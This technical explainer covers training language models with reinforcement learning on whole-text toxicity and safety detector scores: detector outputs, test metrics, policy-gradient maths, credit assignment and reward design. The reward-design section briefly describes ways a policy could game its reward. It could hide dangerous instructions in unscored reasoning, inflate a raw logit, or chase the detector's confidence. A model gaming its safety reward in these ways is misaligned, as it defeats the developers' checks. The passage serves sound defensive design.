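# Training language models on toxicity and content detectors that score whole texts

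## What detectors return and how language models learn

Toxicity detectors and other content detectors are classifiers that read a text and return a score, such as the probability that readers would find it insulting, or a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Websites run them on readers' comments. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, run them on training data and on what the finished models write. Developers can also use a detector during training. The language model writes a text, the detector scores it, and the training procedure changes the model so that its later texts score better.

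### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, which runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the part of a text written so far, the prefix, the model's neural network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one makes its token more likely. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

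$$p_\theta(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and after "The soup was" the logits were 2 for "good", 1 for "cold" and 0 for "vile". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again on the longer prefix. It stops when it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, so a language model defines a probability distribution over texts.

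Most systems slightly alter how they draw the next token. Nucleus sampling, common in research on toxicity, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, often 0.9, and draws only from those. In the soup example, "good" and "cold" together reach 0.91, so "vile" is excluded. The draw is still random, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations on different runs.

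### How it ordinarily learns

In ordinary training the text already exists: people wrote it, and the model learns to predict it. At every position the network sees the true prefix and assigns a probability to the token that really came next. The cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The sum has one term per token. If the training text continues "The soup was" with "cold", the term for that position is $-\ln 0.245$, about 1.41. The term would be 0.41 for the likelier "good" and 2.41 for the unlikely "vile".

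Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which holds for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss, through the softmax and the logits, down through the layers of the network. For each token, the derivative of the loss term with respect to the logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the one in the text. In the example, this gives +0.67 for "good", −0.76 for "cold" and +0.09 for "vile". The training program moves the weights a small step against the gradient, which raises the logit of "cold" and lowers the other two, "good" more than "vile" because its derivative is larger.

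Because the whole text is known in advance, the program can compute all the terms of the loss in one pass. A text of 500 tokens gives 500 corrections, one for each position. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, uses the same loss.

The training loss has no term for whether a text is worth imitating. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for training away unwanted behaviour, notes that developers usually train models only to assign high probability to their raw data, and that such models sometimes write toxic text.

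### What a detector gives back

Much of the research on toxic language models has relied on Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. A user submits a text and a list of attributes, and the API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gets a toxicity score of 0.9. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the conversation. It also lists narrower attributes, such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack.

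*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a newer version of the underlying model computes a single score. The network reads the text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it does not share a language model's tokens. It groups the bytes into short stretches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Then it keeps only the vector at a dummy position in front of the text, and a final layer turns that vector into a single value. Chromium's *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments*, a reference page for the service, also lists an optional setting that returns scores for parts of a comment where the model can supply them. Work on training language models has mostly used the single full-text score.

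Sources disagree about what a score of 0.9 means. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party copy of notes from Perspective's documentation, it predicts that nine in ten people would consider the comment toxic. The training labels fit this reading, since three to ten raters tagged each comment and the label is the share who tagged it toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) also read the score as a probability in *RealToxicityPrompts*, because the model is calibrated, meaning that a further step fits its raw outputs to observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, pointing out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real collection. They add that the raters applied a looser rule than the public definition, counting a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to affect the discussion.

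In the half-toxic collection, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. Where only one text in fifty is toxic, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%, assuming that toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same in both places. It seems safer to use the score to rank texts than to read it as the probability that a text is toxic.

Jigsaw will also shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend detectors with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. A provider cannot change or withdraw such detectors remotely.

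Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example for the language-model training library TRL, uses a hate-speech classifier that anybody can download. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues present this classifier in *LFTW R4 Target*. It is built on RoBERTa, a network that developers commonly fine-tune to classify texts, and it returns one logit for "neutral" and one for "toxic". Softmax turns these into probabilities, as it does with the logits for a vocabulary, so logits of 3 for "neutral" and −1 for "toxic" give a toxicity probability of about 0.018. When measuring toxicity, Hugging Face gave the classifier only the newly written text, without the prompt, so that an offensive prompt did not count against a harmless continuation.

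Guard models are detectors built from language models, and they answer in words. Qwen, the team at the Chinese company Alibaba that develops the language models of the same name, published a family of them called Qwen3Guard. Its prompt tells the guard model what the safety policy is and supplies the conversation, and the guard model writes out a verdict on the user's message or on the reply. Qwen (2025) defines three verdicts:

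- "Unsafe" covers content that is harmful in most settings.
- "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context, or on which applications may disagree.
- "Safe" covers content that is harmless in most settings.

The verdict comes with a category of harm and, for replies, a line on whether the reply refused the user's request. A developer who needs a two-way answer can count controversial cases as unsafe, which Qwen calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. (A separate variant judges tokens while a model is still writing.)

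Human annotators and existing data supplied few examples for the middle label, "controversial", so Qwen trained pairs of classifiers on different mixes of safe and unsafe texts. One classifier in each pair leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe", and Qwen labelled a text "controversial" when the two disagreed. The label therefore marks texts near the border between safe and unsafe, and changing the training mix would change which texts receive it.

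Qwen3Guard and Perspective also detect different things. Qwen3Guard puts insults and hate speech in one category, "unethical acts", and has other categories for violence, illegal acts, self-harm, private information and copyright. Polite instructions for a burglary fit its definition of harmful content, though nothing in them is rude. Text that passes one detector may therefore fail another, and a model trained on either detector's output will learn that detector's standard for acceptable text.

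### The usual test bed

Researchers compare language models using prompts that may lead them to produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of English web pages and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, because a random sample would contain few toxic sentences. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as the original continuation. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while the rest count as non-toxic. In one record, which Hugging Face reproduces, the prompt comes from a news story about a police officer who lied in court and scores 0.17 for toxicity. The original continuation, about drug evidence against an armed suspect, also scores 0.17 for toxicity, but it scores 0.31 for threat, compared with 0.13 for the prompt.

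A test run samples several continuations for each prompt and scores every one. With a set $P$ of prompts, $K$ continuations $y_{x,1}, \dots, y_{x,K}$ for each prompt $x$, and a detector $t$, the average maximum toxicity is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\; \max_{i \le K}\, t(y_{x,i})$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's $K$ continuations, averaged over prompts. The toxic probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the $K$ continuations scores 0.5 or higher. Gehman and colleagues set $K$ to 25 and let each continuation run to 20 tokens. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and the last scores 0.8, the maximum is 0.8 and the prompt counts as toxic, although the average is only 0.13. Both measures are sensitive to rare failures, which makes them suitable for a system that many people will use many times.

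GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxic probability of 0.48 on the harmless prompts. The figures were 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic prompts. The much larger GPT-3 did no better. These results are for raw models from 2020 and earlier, which had learned little besides how to continue web text.

The figures also depend heavily on the number of samples. If every continuation had the same 2.6% chance of being toxic, 25 samples would include at least one toxic text 48% of the time, and ten samples only 23%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a similarly designed multilingual test, uses ten samples of up to 512 tokens and also reports the plain average, so its numbers are not comparable with those of 2020. Scores from different dates are not comparable either. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective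 and found 49% fewer toxic ones. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark changed too. The scale also depends on the detector. Using the RoBERTa classifier, Hugging Face measured a mean toxicity of 0.016 for GPT-2 on a subset of the same prompts.

A model could score well on toxicity by writing gibberish, so researchers also report perplexity, a rough stand-in for fluency. A second language model $q$, which takes no part in the training, reads the text and assigns a probability to each token:

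$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the cross-entropy loss averaged over tokens and exponentiated. Lu and colleagues computed it with a second model, GPT2-XL, the largest of the GPT-2 family. A perplexity of 11 means that GPT2-XL predicted the text about as well as if each token had been a random pick from 11 equally likely ones. Continuations by plain GPT-2 had a perplexity of 11.3. GeDi, an older method that steers the choice of tokens during writing, cut the toxic probability from 0.52 to 0.22 but raised perplexity to 60. Low perplexity doesn't prove quality, because dull and repetitive text is easy to predict, so Lu and colleagues also measured how varied the wording was and asked people to compare the outputs.

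Simple remedies leave most of the toxicity in place. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero, and the toxic probability of GPT-2 on harmless prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, presumably because people can be abusive without using any of those words. A detector takes in more than a word list does. Lu and colleagues accordingly set out to adjust the model until it writes what the detector prefers. They turned Perspective's score around, so that 1 stood for harmless and 0 for toxic, and used the result as a reward $r(x, y)$, the number that training tries to raise. In symbols, the wish is to find weights $\theta$ that make

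$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

as large as possible, where the expectation runs over prompts and over the texts that the model itself writes in reply, while those texts stay about as fluent as before.

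## Where the gradient stops, and what one score leaves unsaid about tokens

Raising the expected reward would be routine if backpropagation could carry a derivative from the detector's score back to the language model's weights. Lu and colleagues say detectors are not directly differentiable because they "score full text samples from the model rather than providing token-by-token feedback". This explanation combines two separate problems. Derivatives cannot pass from the score to the weights, and the feedback is coarse because one number covers a text of many tokens. Scoring every token would make the feedback more detailed, but derivatives still could not reach the weights.

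### The break at the sampled token

In the soup example, the chain breaks when the program chooses the next token. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "good" if the number is below 0.665, "cold" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "vile" if it is higher. Suppose the reward is 1 for "good" or "cold" and 0 for "vile". If the random number is 0.5, the program writes "good" and the reward is 1. Raising the logit of "vile" from 0 to 0.1 moves the borders to 0.659 and 0.901, but a random number of 0.5 still produces "good" and a reward of 1. The derivative of this text's reward with respect to the logit is therefore zero, and the same holds for nearly every other random number. For draws between 0.901 and 0.910, the word changes from "cold" to "vile" and the reward drops from 1 to 0 in a single jump, where the derivative doesn't exist.

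The reward averaged over all draws falls smoothly from 0.910 to 0.901. Training requires the slope of that average, and differentiating sampled texts one at a time cannot give it.

Williams (1992) pointed out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that backpropagation can pass through a random number generator if its output is a smooth function of its settings and some independent noise. A draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ has this form, $y = \mu + \sigma z$, so raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by 0.01 for the same noise $z$. Backpropagation can give the wrong gradient when the output can only jump between separate values. If $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the average of $y^2$ is $p$, which rises at a rate of 1 as $p$ rises. But the derivative of $y^2$ is $2y$, which averages $2p$. When $p$ is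 0.1, backpropagating as if $y$ could change smoothly would give a rate of 0.2 instead of 1.

Token choices are also discrete, so the gradient can't pass through them. Relaxations such as Gumbel-Softmax avoid this by replacing the chosen token with a smooth mixture of tokens, but the detector then scores that mixture instead of ordinary text.

### Gradients inside the detector

A neural network classifier that scores a whole text first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Every later step, up to the final probability, is differentiable, or close enough for backpropagation. Backpropagating from the single score for the text therefore gives a separate gradient for each token position, which shows how the score would change if the embedding there moved slightly.

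In a second set of experiments, on positive and negative sentiment, Lu and colleagues took their reward from a classifier with downloadable weights, so they could have computed such gradients for it. They used only the score it returned, between 0 and 1, as they did with Perspective, because their method requires nothing more.

These inner gradients are a poor substitute for token-level feedback in any case. The gradient at the embedding of "vile" describes how the score changes very close to that embedding, where almost none of the points correspond to tokens. The embedding of "cold" may be too far away for that gradient to predict its effect on the score well.

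Some detectors don't give a developer a usable gradient. Perspective's weights, for instance, stay on the provider's servers, so a developer cannot backpropagate through the service. The developer can send an edited text and compare the two scores, but each edit takes another request. A detector that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a constant answer on each side of its threshold, so the gradient there is zero. If the weights are available, the developer can use the probability behind the label instead.

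Mismatched vocabularies also make it harder to pass gradients from the detector to the language model. The language model might represent "unkind" as one token where the detector uses "un" and "kind". Converting between them requires turning the tokens back into characters and splitting them again, which has no derivative. This is easy for a finished text but much harder for a relaxation, because a mixture of 30% "unkind" and 70% "tired" has no obvious counterpart in the detector's vocabulary.

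A detector with open weights and the language model's own vocabulary avoids all of these obstacles, and it might even score each token separately. It could identify the toxic word by giving "vile" a toxicity of 0.95 and the other words almost nothing. But the program has already sampled the word, so the derivative of that score with respect to the logits is still zero.

The same point has a compact form in symbols. For a given text $y$, the reward $r(x,y)$ from a fixed detector does not contain the language model's weights $\theta$ at all, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, deal with a case where the reward does contain them. They train a language model to grade answers. The model writes out some reasoning $c$ and then assigns probabilities to the possible grades, and the reward depends on how far the average grade lies from the correct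 one. The average grade is a smooth function of the weights, and the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(\theta,x,c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\theta,x,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta r(\theta,x,c)\,\big]$$

Ordinary backpropagation computes the term $\nabla_\theta r$. The gradient also has a log-probability term because the model samples its reasoning. With a fixed outside detector, $\nabla_\theta r$ is zero, so only the log-probability term is left.

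### The policy-gradient identity

That term comes from a short derivation. The expected reward for a prompt $x$ is a sum over all possible texts, each text's reward weighted by its probability. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The chain rule gives $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, and therefore $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Putting this into the sum turns it back into an average over texts that the model writes:

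$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The last step holds because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In practice, the training program samples some texts, computes the expression in brackets for each, and takes the mean. This mean is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning it is right on average.

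Williams proved this for a family of training rules he named REINFORCE, including a version in which a network acts for many steps and receives one reward at the end. A language model fits his scheme well because it involves chance only when the program draws a token. Everything from the weights up to the token's probability is deterministic, and backpropagation handles that part, starting from the log-probability of the token drawn.

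The sum over tokens is the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss. A policy-gradient step therefore fine-tunes the model on its own text, with the size of the step set by the reward. If harmless texts get a reward of 1 and toxic texts get 0, the model learns to imitate only the harmless ones. The estimate uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a web service, a thresholded label or a human reader.

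The same number $r(x,y)$ multiplies the term for every token, but the terms themselves differ in size. As in ordinary training, the term for a token's own logit is 1 minus the token's probability, so it is 0.01 for a token the model gave a 99% chance and 0.8 for one it gave a 20% chance.

Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the reward $r$ leaves the average gradient unchanged. The subtracted term is $b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, which equals $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, pushes the model toward texts that score above the baseline and away from texts that score below it.

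*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes two common baselines that require several texts for the same prompt. The first is the mean reward of the other texts. The second is the mean reward of the whole group, with the advantage also divided by the spread of the rewards. With either baseline, every token in a text receives the same advantage. Group methods work this way, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds further machinery to the same estimate.

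### How averaging singles out a token

Suppose a model writes two-token texts. The first token is A or B, both harmless, each with probability 0.5. The second is a slur with probability 0.2 and otherwise a harmless word. The reward is 0 if the text contains the slur and 1 otherwise. The table gives the estimated gradient from each possible text for the logits of A and the slur, with no baseline and with the mean reward of 0.8 as the baseline.

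| Text | Probability | Reward | A, no baseline | Slur, no baseline | A, baseline 0.8 | Slur, baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless word | 0.4 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.04 |
| B, harmless word | 0.4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| A, slur | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.64 |
| B, slur | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.64 |
| Average | | | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |

The averages are exactly right. A and B do not affect the reward, so the gradient for A is zero. The expected reward is 1 minus the slur's probability, so its slope with respect to the slur's logit is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.

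The update from a single text is misleading. Without the baseline, the text "A, harmless word" pushes the model towards A by 0.5 and away from the slur by only 0.2, so the irrelevant choice gets the bigger push. The pushes on A cancel only over many texts. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 without the baseline and 0.04 with it.

In a longer text this noise adds up. Suppose a text contains the slur's position and 99 independent harmless choices like the one between A and B. Even with the baseline, each harmless choice contributes a variance of 0.04, for a total of 3.96, while the square of the useful gradient is 0.16² = 0.0256. Averaging over $n$ texts divides the variance by $n$, so it takes about 155 texts to bring the summed noise down to the level of the signal. Without the baseline it would take about 770. After 155 texts, each of the 99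 harmless logits still receives a random push of around 0.016, a tenth of the push on the slur.

The model learns about single tokens from whole-text scores, through averages over many texts. Williams described REINFORCE rules as measuring how variations in a unit's behaviour correlate with variations in the reward. He reported that his version with one reward at the end of many steps was especially slow, which he blamed on its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

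The number of texts in the example grows in proportion to their length. It is about 30 for texts of 20 tokens, the length Gehman and colleagues used for their toxicity test, and about 780 for texts of 500 tokens. Real text adds less noise per token than the example, because many tokens are nearly certain given their prefix. A choice between two tokens at 95% and 5% adds only about a fifth as much noise as an even choice. But the noise can do more harm than in the example, because all positions share the same weights and noise from one position can disturb the model's behaviour at others.

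### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens caused a text's score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. Most are about models that solve mathematical problems or use software tools, where a single answer may run to tens of thousands of tokens. According to the survey, giving every token the same advantage is a crude approximation but works for shorter texts, which fits the arithmetic above.

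Zhang defines a token's credit as the difference in expected reward between keeping the token and replacing it with an alternative, when the prefix is the same and the model continues in the same way in both cases. The credit therefore depends on the alternative. Replacing "vile" with "cold" may raise the reward a great deal, while replacing it with "disgusting" may change nothing.

Some texts are toxic only because of a combination of words. Suppose a model fills the first blank in "Those … are …" with "people" or "cats" and the second with "animals" or "tired", each with probability 0.5, and a detector gives a low score only to "Those people are animals". That score does not show whether "people" or "animals" was responsible. The policy gradient is −0.125 for the logit of "animals" after "people", zero for the logit of "animals" after "cats", and −0.125 for the logit of "people". The model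 therefore learns to avoid the insult but also to mention people less often, because half of its sentences about people scored badly. Once the insult is rare, the gradient against "people" shrinks, but the reward does not bring mentions of people back to their earlier frequency. A penalty for diverging from the original model can help to do so.

Credit assignment is still needed when each token gets its own feedback. Williams noted that when a reward arrives at every step, and depends only on earlier steps, the training rule can do better than use the total. A token cannot have caused a penalty that came before it. If the slur is the second of 100 tokens and a token-level detector penalises it immediately, the 98 later tokens are not penalised, and the noise from harmless tokens falls from 3.96 to 0.04. If the slur is the last token, all 99 earlier tokens could have led up to it, and the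 noise stays at 3.96. To avoid penalising harmless earlier tokens too, the training program needs a prediction, at each prefix, of the reward still to come, which a second network called a value model can be trained to supply.

### What coarse feedback costs in theory

In the example, one simple way of learning needs 155 texts. Theorists have asked how many texts any method would need if it had only full-text scores, and their answers look contradictory.

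Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, argue that a learner can need to try far more responses when it receives one score for a whole response than when it receives a score for each token. Their learner looks for the best response to one fixed prompt, where a response is $H$ tokens long and the vocabulary has $A$ tokens. The reward is the response's log-probability under a powerful language model, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They assume that this model gives at least one response a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more, where $\xi$ is usually much smaller than $H$. They argue that a learner that receives only the total must try all $A^H$ responses, while one that receives the separate terms needs to try at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$. With $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, these numbers are eight and four.

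The learner saves work by discarding prefixes. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their running total cannot rise as a response gets longer. Once the total for a prefix drops below the level that the best response is known to reach, the learner can rule out every response that starts with that prefix. The total for a finished response does not show where the drop happened.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to toxicity detectors. A detector's score can rise and then fall as a text grows, for example when a writer quotes an abusive sentence and then condemns it. Unlike a language model, the learner in the proof cannot generalise from one response to similar ones. Its task is also far harder than detoxification. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 20 tokens, the count is about $10^{94}$ without token rewards and still about $10^{14}$ with them for $\xi = 2$.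 Nobody trains at either scale, because a developer wants toxic texts to become rarer and does not need to find the single best text.

Their experiments are closer to practice. Common PPO programs place the full-text reward on the last token and give the others only the KL penalty, which discourages straying from the reference model. Zhong and colleagues rewarded every token instead. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train one model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and based each token's reward on how much that training had raised or lowered its log-probability. They then trained another model on these rewards with PPO, so they still used the policy gradient. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, the model won 27.0% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 19.5% for ordinary PPO. The useful token-level signal came from preference labels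 that compared only whole responses.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such a conversion can work in general. They compare process supervision, which means a reward for each step, with outcome supervision, which means only the total. Their learner has a fixed collection of $n$ past attempts with their totals. It searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals, and then treats those step rewards as if somebody had measured them. For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected reward and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its expected reward according to the fitted function. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

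$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$H$ is again the number of steps. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy $\pi$. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data did so. The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, that each step reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

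Jia and colleagues show that large errors in the fitted step rewards cannot keep cancelling within each total if many attempts pass through the same state. Errors after that state would have to cancel any error before it. But what follows the state varies independently of how it was reached, so the fitted totals would soon stop matching the data.

In the slur example, suppose such a learner knew in advance that one option at one of the 100 positions causes every low score. A wrong guess about a harmless position agrees with each new score only half the time, by chance, so after 12 texts an average of 0.05 of the 198 such guesses would still fit the data. Using the same scores, the policy gradient needed about 155 texts before its signal matched its noise. The difference comes from the assumption about how the score arises, which appears in the theorem as a short list of candidates $\mathcal{R}$.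 Jia and colleagues likewise suspect that any advantage of process supervision in experiments reflects the training methods in use. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found such an advantage when it compared detectors of correct mathematical solutions. Those trained on step-by-step labels picked better solutions at every amount of training data.

"No harder" in this theorem allows for factors that grow as a power of the length. The bound contains $H^{3/2}$ outside the square root, so keeping it constant as texts grow from 20 to 100 steps takes 125 times as much data. Step-by-step labels could therefore still be well worth having. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on verifying chains of reasoning, derives that such labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for chains of 20 steps and about 22 for chains of 100. It treats this as compatible with the result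 of Jia and colleagues.

The proof has a more serious limit for language models, because it depends on different attempts reaching the same state. When a model writes token by token, the state is the whole prefix, so two texts that differ in their first word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole texts. The ratio $C$ can become enormous. If training makes each of 100 tokens in some text 1.2 times as likely, the whole text becomes about 83 million times as likely. The assumption that step rewards add up to the total also no longer rules out any full-text score, because the last token can get the whole score and the others nothing. A learner could fit the data perfectly this way and learn nothing about the earlier tokens.

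The results change again when the learner gathers new data during training, as it does in most reinforcement learning on language models. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that totals are again almost as good as step rewards if a suitable measure of coverage stays small. They also construct a family of two-step problems where totals are far worse. The number of attempts every method needs with totals alone grows exponentially in $d$, the number of unknown quantities in the reward function, while a known method that uses step rewards needs a number that grows roughly as $d^2$.

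The disadvantage of coarse feedback depends mostly on coverage and on what the learner can assume about the score. Coverage may be fairly good for detoxification. Suppose a new model writes exactly what the old model wrote, with the toxic texts left out. If one text in five was toxic, each remaining text becomes 1.25 times as likely, whatever its length, and no model can score higher with a yes-or-no reward. For a prompt that led to toxic text nine times in ten, this ratio would be 10, which is still modest. The ratio grows large only if training moves the model much further from its starting point than removing the toxic texts requires.

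## Preparing the detector and turning its output into a reward

The calculations above took the reward $r(x, y)$ as given. In practice, a developer has to build it from a detector's output, and how they build it affects what the policy learns.

### Which text to score

For a model that only continues a prompt, it makes sense to score the continuation alone, as Hugging Face did when measuring toxicity. The policy cannot change the prompt, and an abusive prompt can shrink the score differences between continuations. Two continuations that would score 0.05 and 0.90 alone might score 0.93 and 0.97 if the detector scored them together with an insulting prompt.

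A chatbot's reply often makes sense only alongside the question. "Yes, every one of them" is harmless if the user asked whether the library books are overdue, but vicious if the user asked whether the villagers deserve a beating. Guard models therefore take the conversation as input along with the reply. Context can also show that a text that looks toxic is acceptable. Perspective scores texts in isolation, and Hartmann and colleagues list the errors that researchers have traced to this. It flags counterspeech, which opposes hateful posts and often repeats their words, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for use among themselves.

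Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If the detector scores only the answer, the policy can write dangerous instructions in its reasoning without losing any reward. Qwen prevented this in its own training runs by giving a reward only when the guard model labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe. This makes the detector's task harder, because reasoning is long, informal and loosely organised.

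The developer should also check how much of each text the detector scores. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, according to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and Perspective's published documentation did not mention the limit. A 20-token continuation fits within that limit, but a 512-token response runs to roughly 2,000 characters in English, so about three quarters of it would have no effect on the reward.

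### From the detector's output to a number

The simplest reward is 1 if the detector labels a text safe and 0 otherwise. It works with every detector, but it produces many ties. With group methods, if every response to a prompt gets the same label, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Qwen removed such prompts before training.

A graded reward can separate texts that a label ties. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, obtained one from a guard model by looking at the probabilities behind its verdict:

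$$r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) = \frac{p_\varphi(\text{safe} \mid x,y)}{p_\varphi(\text{safe} \mid x,y) + p_\varphi(\text{unsafe} \mid x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\varphi$ the guard model. A guard model is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary when generating its verdict. If "safe" has a probability of 0.60, "unsafe" 0.30 and all other tokens together 0.10, the reward is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67. The softmax denominator cancels, so the reward depends only on the difference between the logits for "safe" and "unsafe".

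Lee and colleagues used this formula in a reinforcement-learning comparison run. ThinkSafe, the method they propose, needs only the label. The model writes responses, the guard model rejects the unsafe ones, and the model trains on the rest.

Suppose four responses to a prompt have safety probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35. All four are labelled unsafe, so a 0/1 reward would give them the same score. With the graded reward, the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.13, which gives advantages of about −0.84, −0.61, −0.23 and +1.69. Training then favours the fourth response, which is the closest to acceptable, so the policy can improve on a prompt even if it has never written a safe answer to it.

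The same arithmetic also causes trouble at the safe end of the scale. Four safe responses with probabilities of 0.9900, 0.9903, 0.9908 and 0.9933 get nearly the same four advantages as the earlier group, although their probabilities differ by only a hundredth as much, because dividing by the spread brings both groups to the same scale. A probability reflects how sure the detector is, not how harmful the text is, and Hartmann and colleagues stress that Perspective's scores do not measure severity. Once nearly all responses are safe, a graded reward may mostly train the policy to write whatever the detector most confidently classifies as safe. Leaving out the division, or treating all scores above 0.95 as equal, would limit this.

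Hugging Face used the detector's raw logit for "neutral" as the reward, before its conversion to a probability. It also tried the probability of "neutral" and the logarithm of the toxicity score, but found that training converged much more smoothly with the raw logit. It gives no figures for this comparison. A plausible reason is that high probabilities are squeezed together near 1. With a logit of −1 for "toxic", raising the logit for "neutral" from 3 to 6 raises the probability of "neutral" only from 0.982 to 0.999.

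The raw "neutral" logit is also a flawed reward, because the policy could raise it without lowering the classifier's toxicity probability, which depends on both logits. A text with logits of 5 for "neutral" and 1 for "toxic" has the same toxicity probability, 0.018, as one with 3 and −1, but its reward is 5 instead of 3. Using the difference between the two logits would fix this and keep the wider scale.

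A detector with three labels allows a reward in tiers, such as 1 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 0 for "unsafe". Choosing the middle value is a judgement about risk. At 0.5, a policy that always writes controversial text gets the same average reward as one that writes safe text half the time and unsafe text the other half. A developer who finds the second policy much worse would want a higher middle value. When Qwen rewarded safety alone, it gave both controversial and unsafe responses 0.

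### Adding a reward for useful answers

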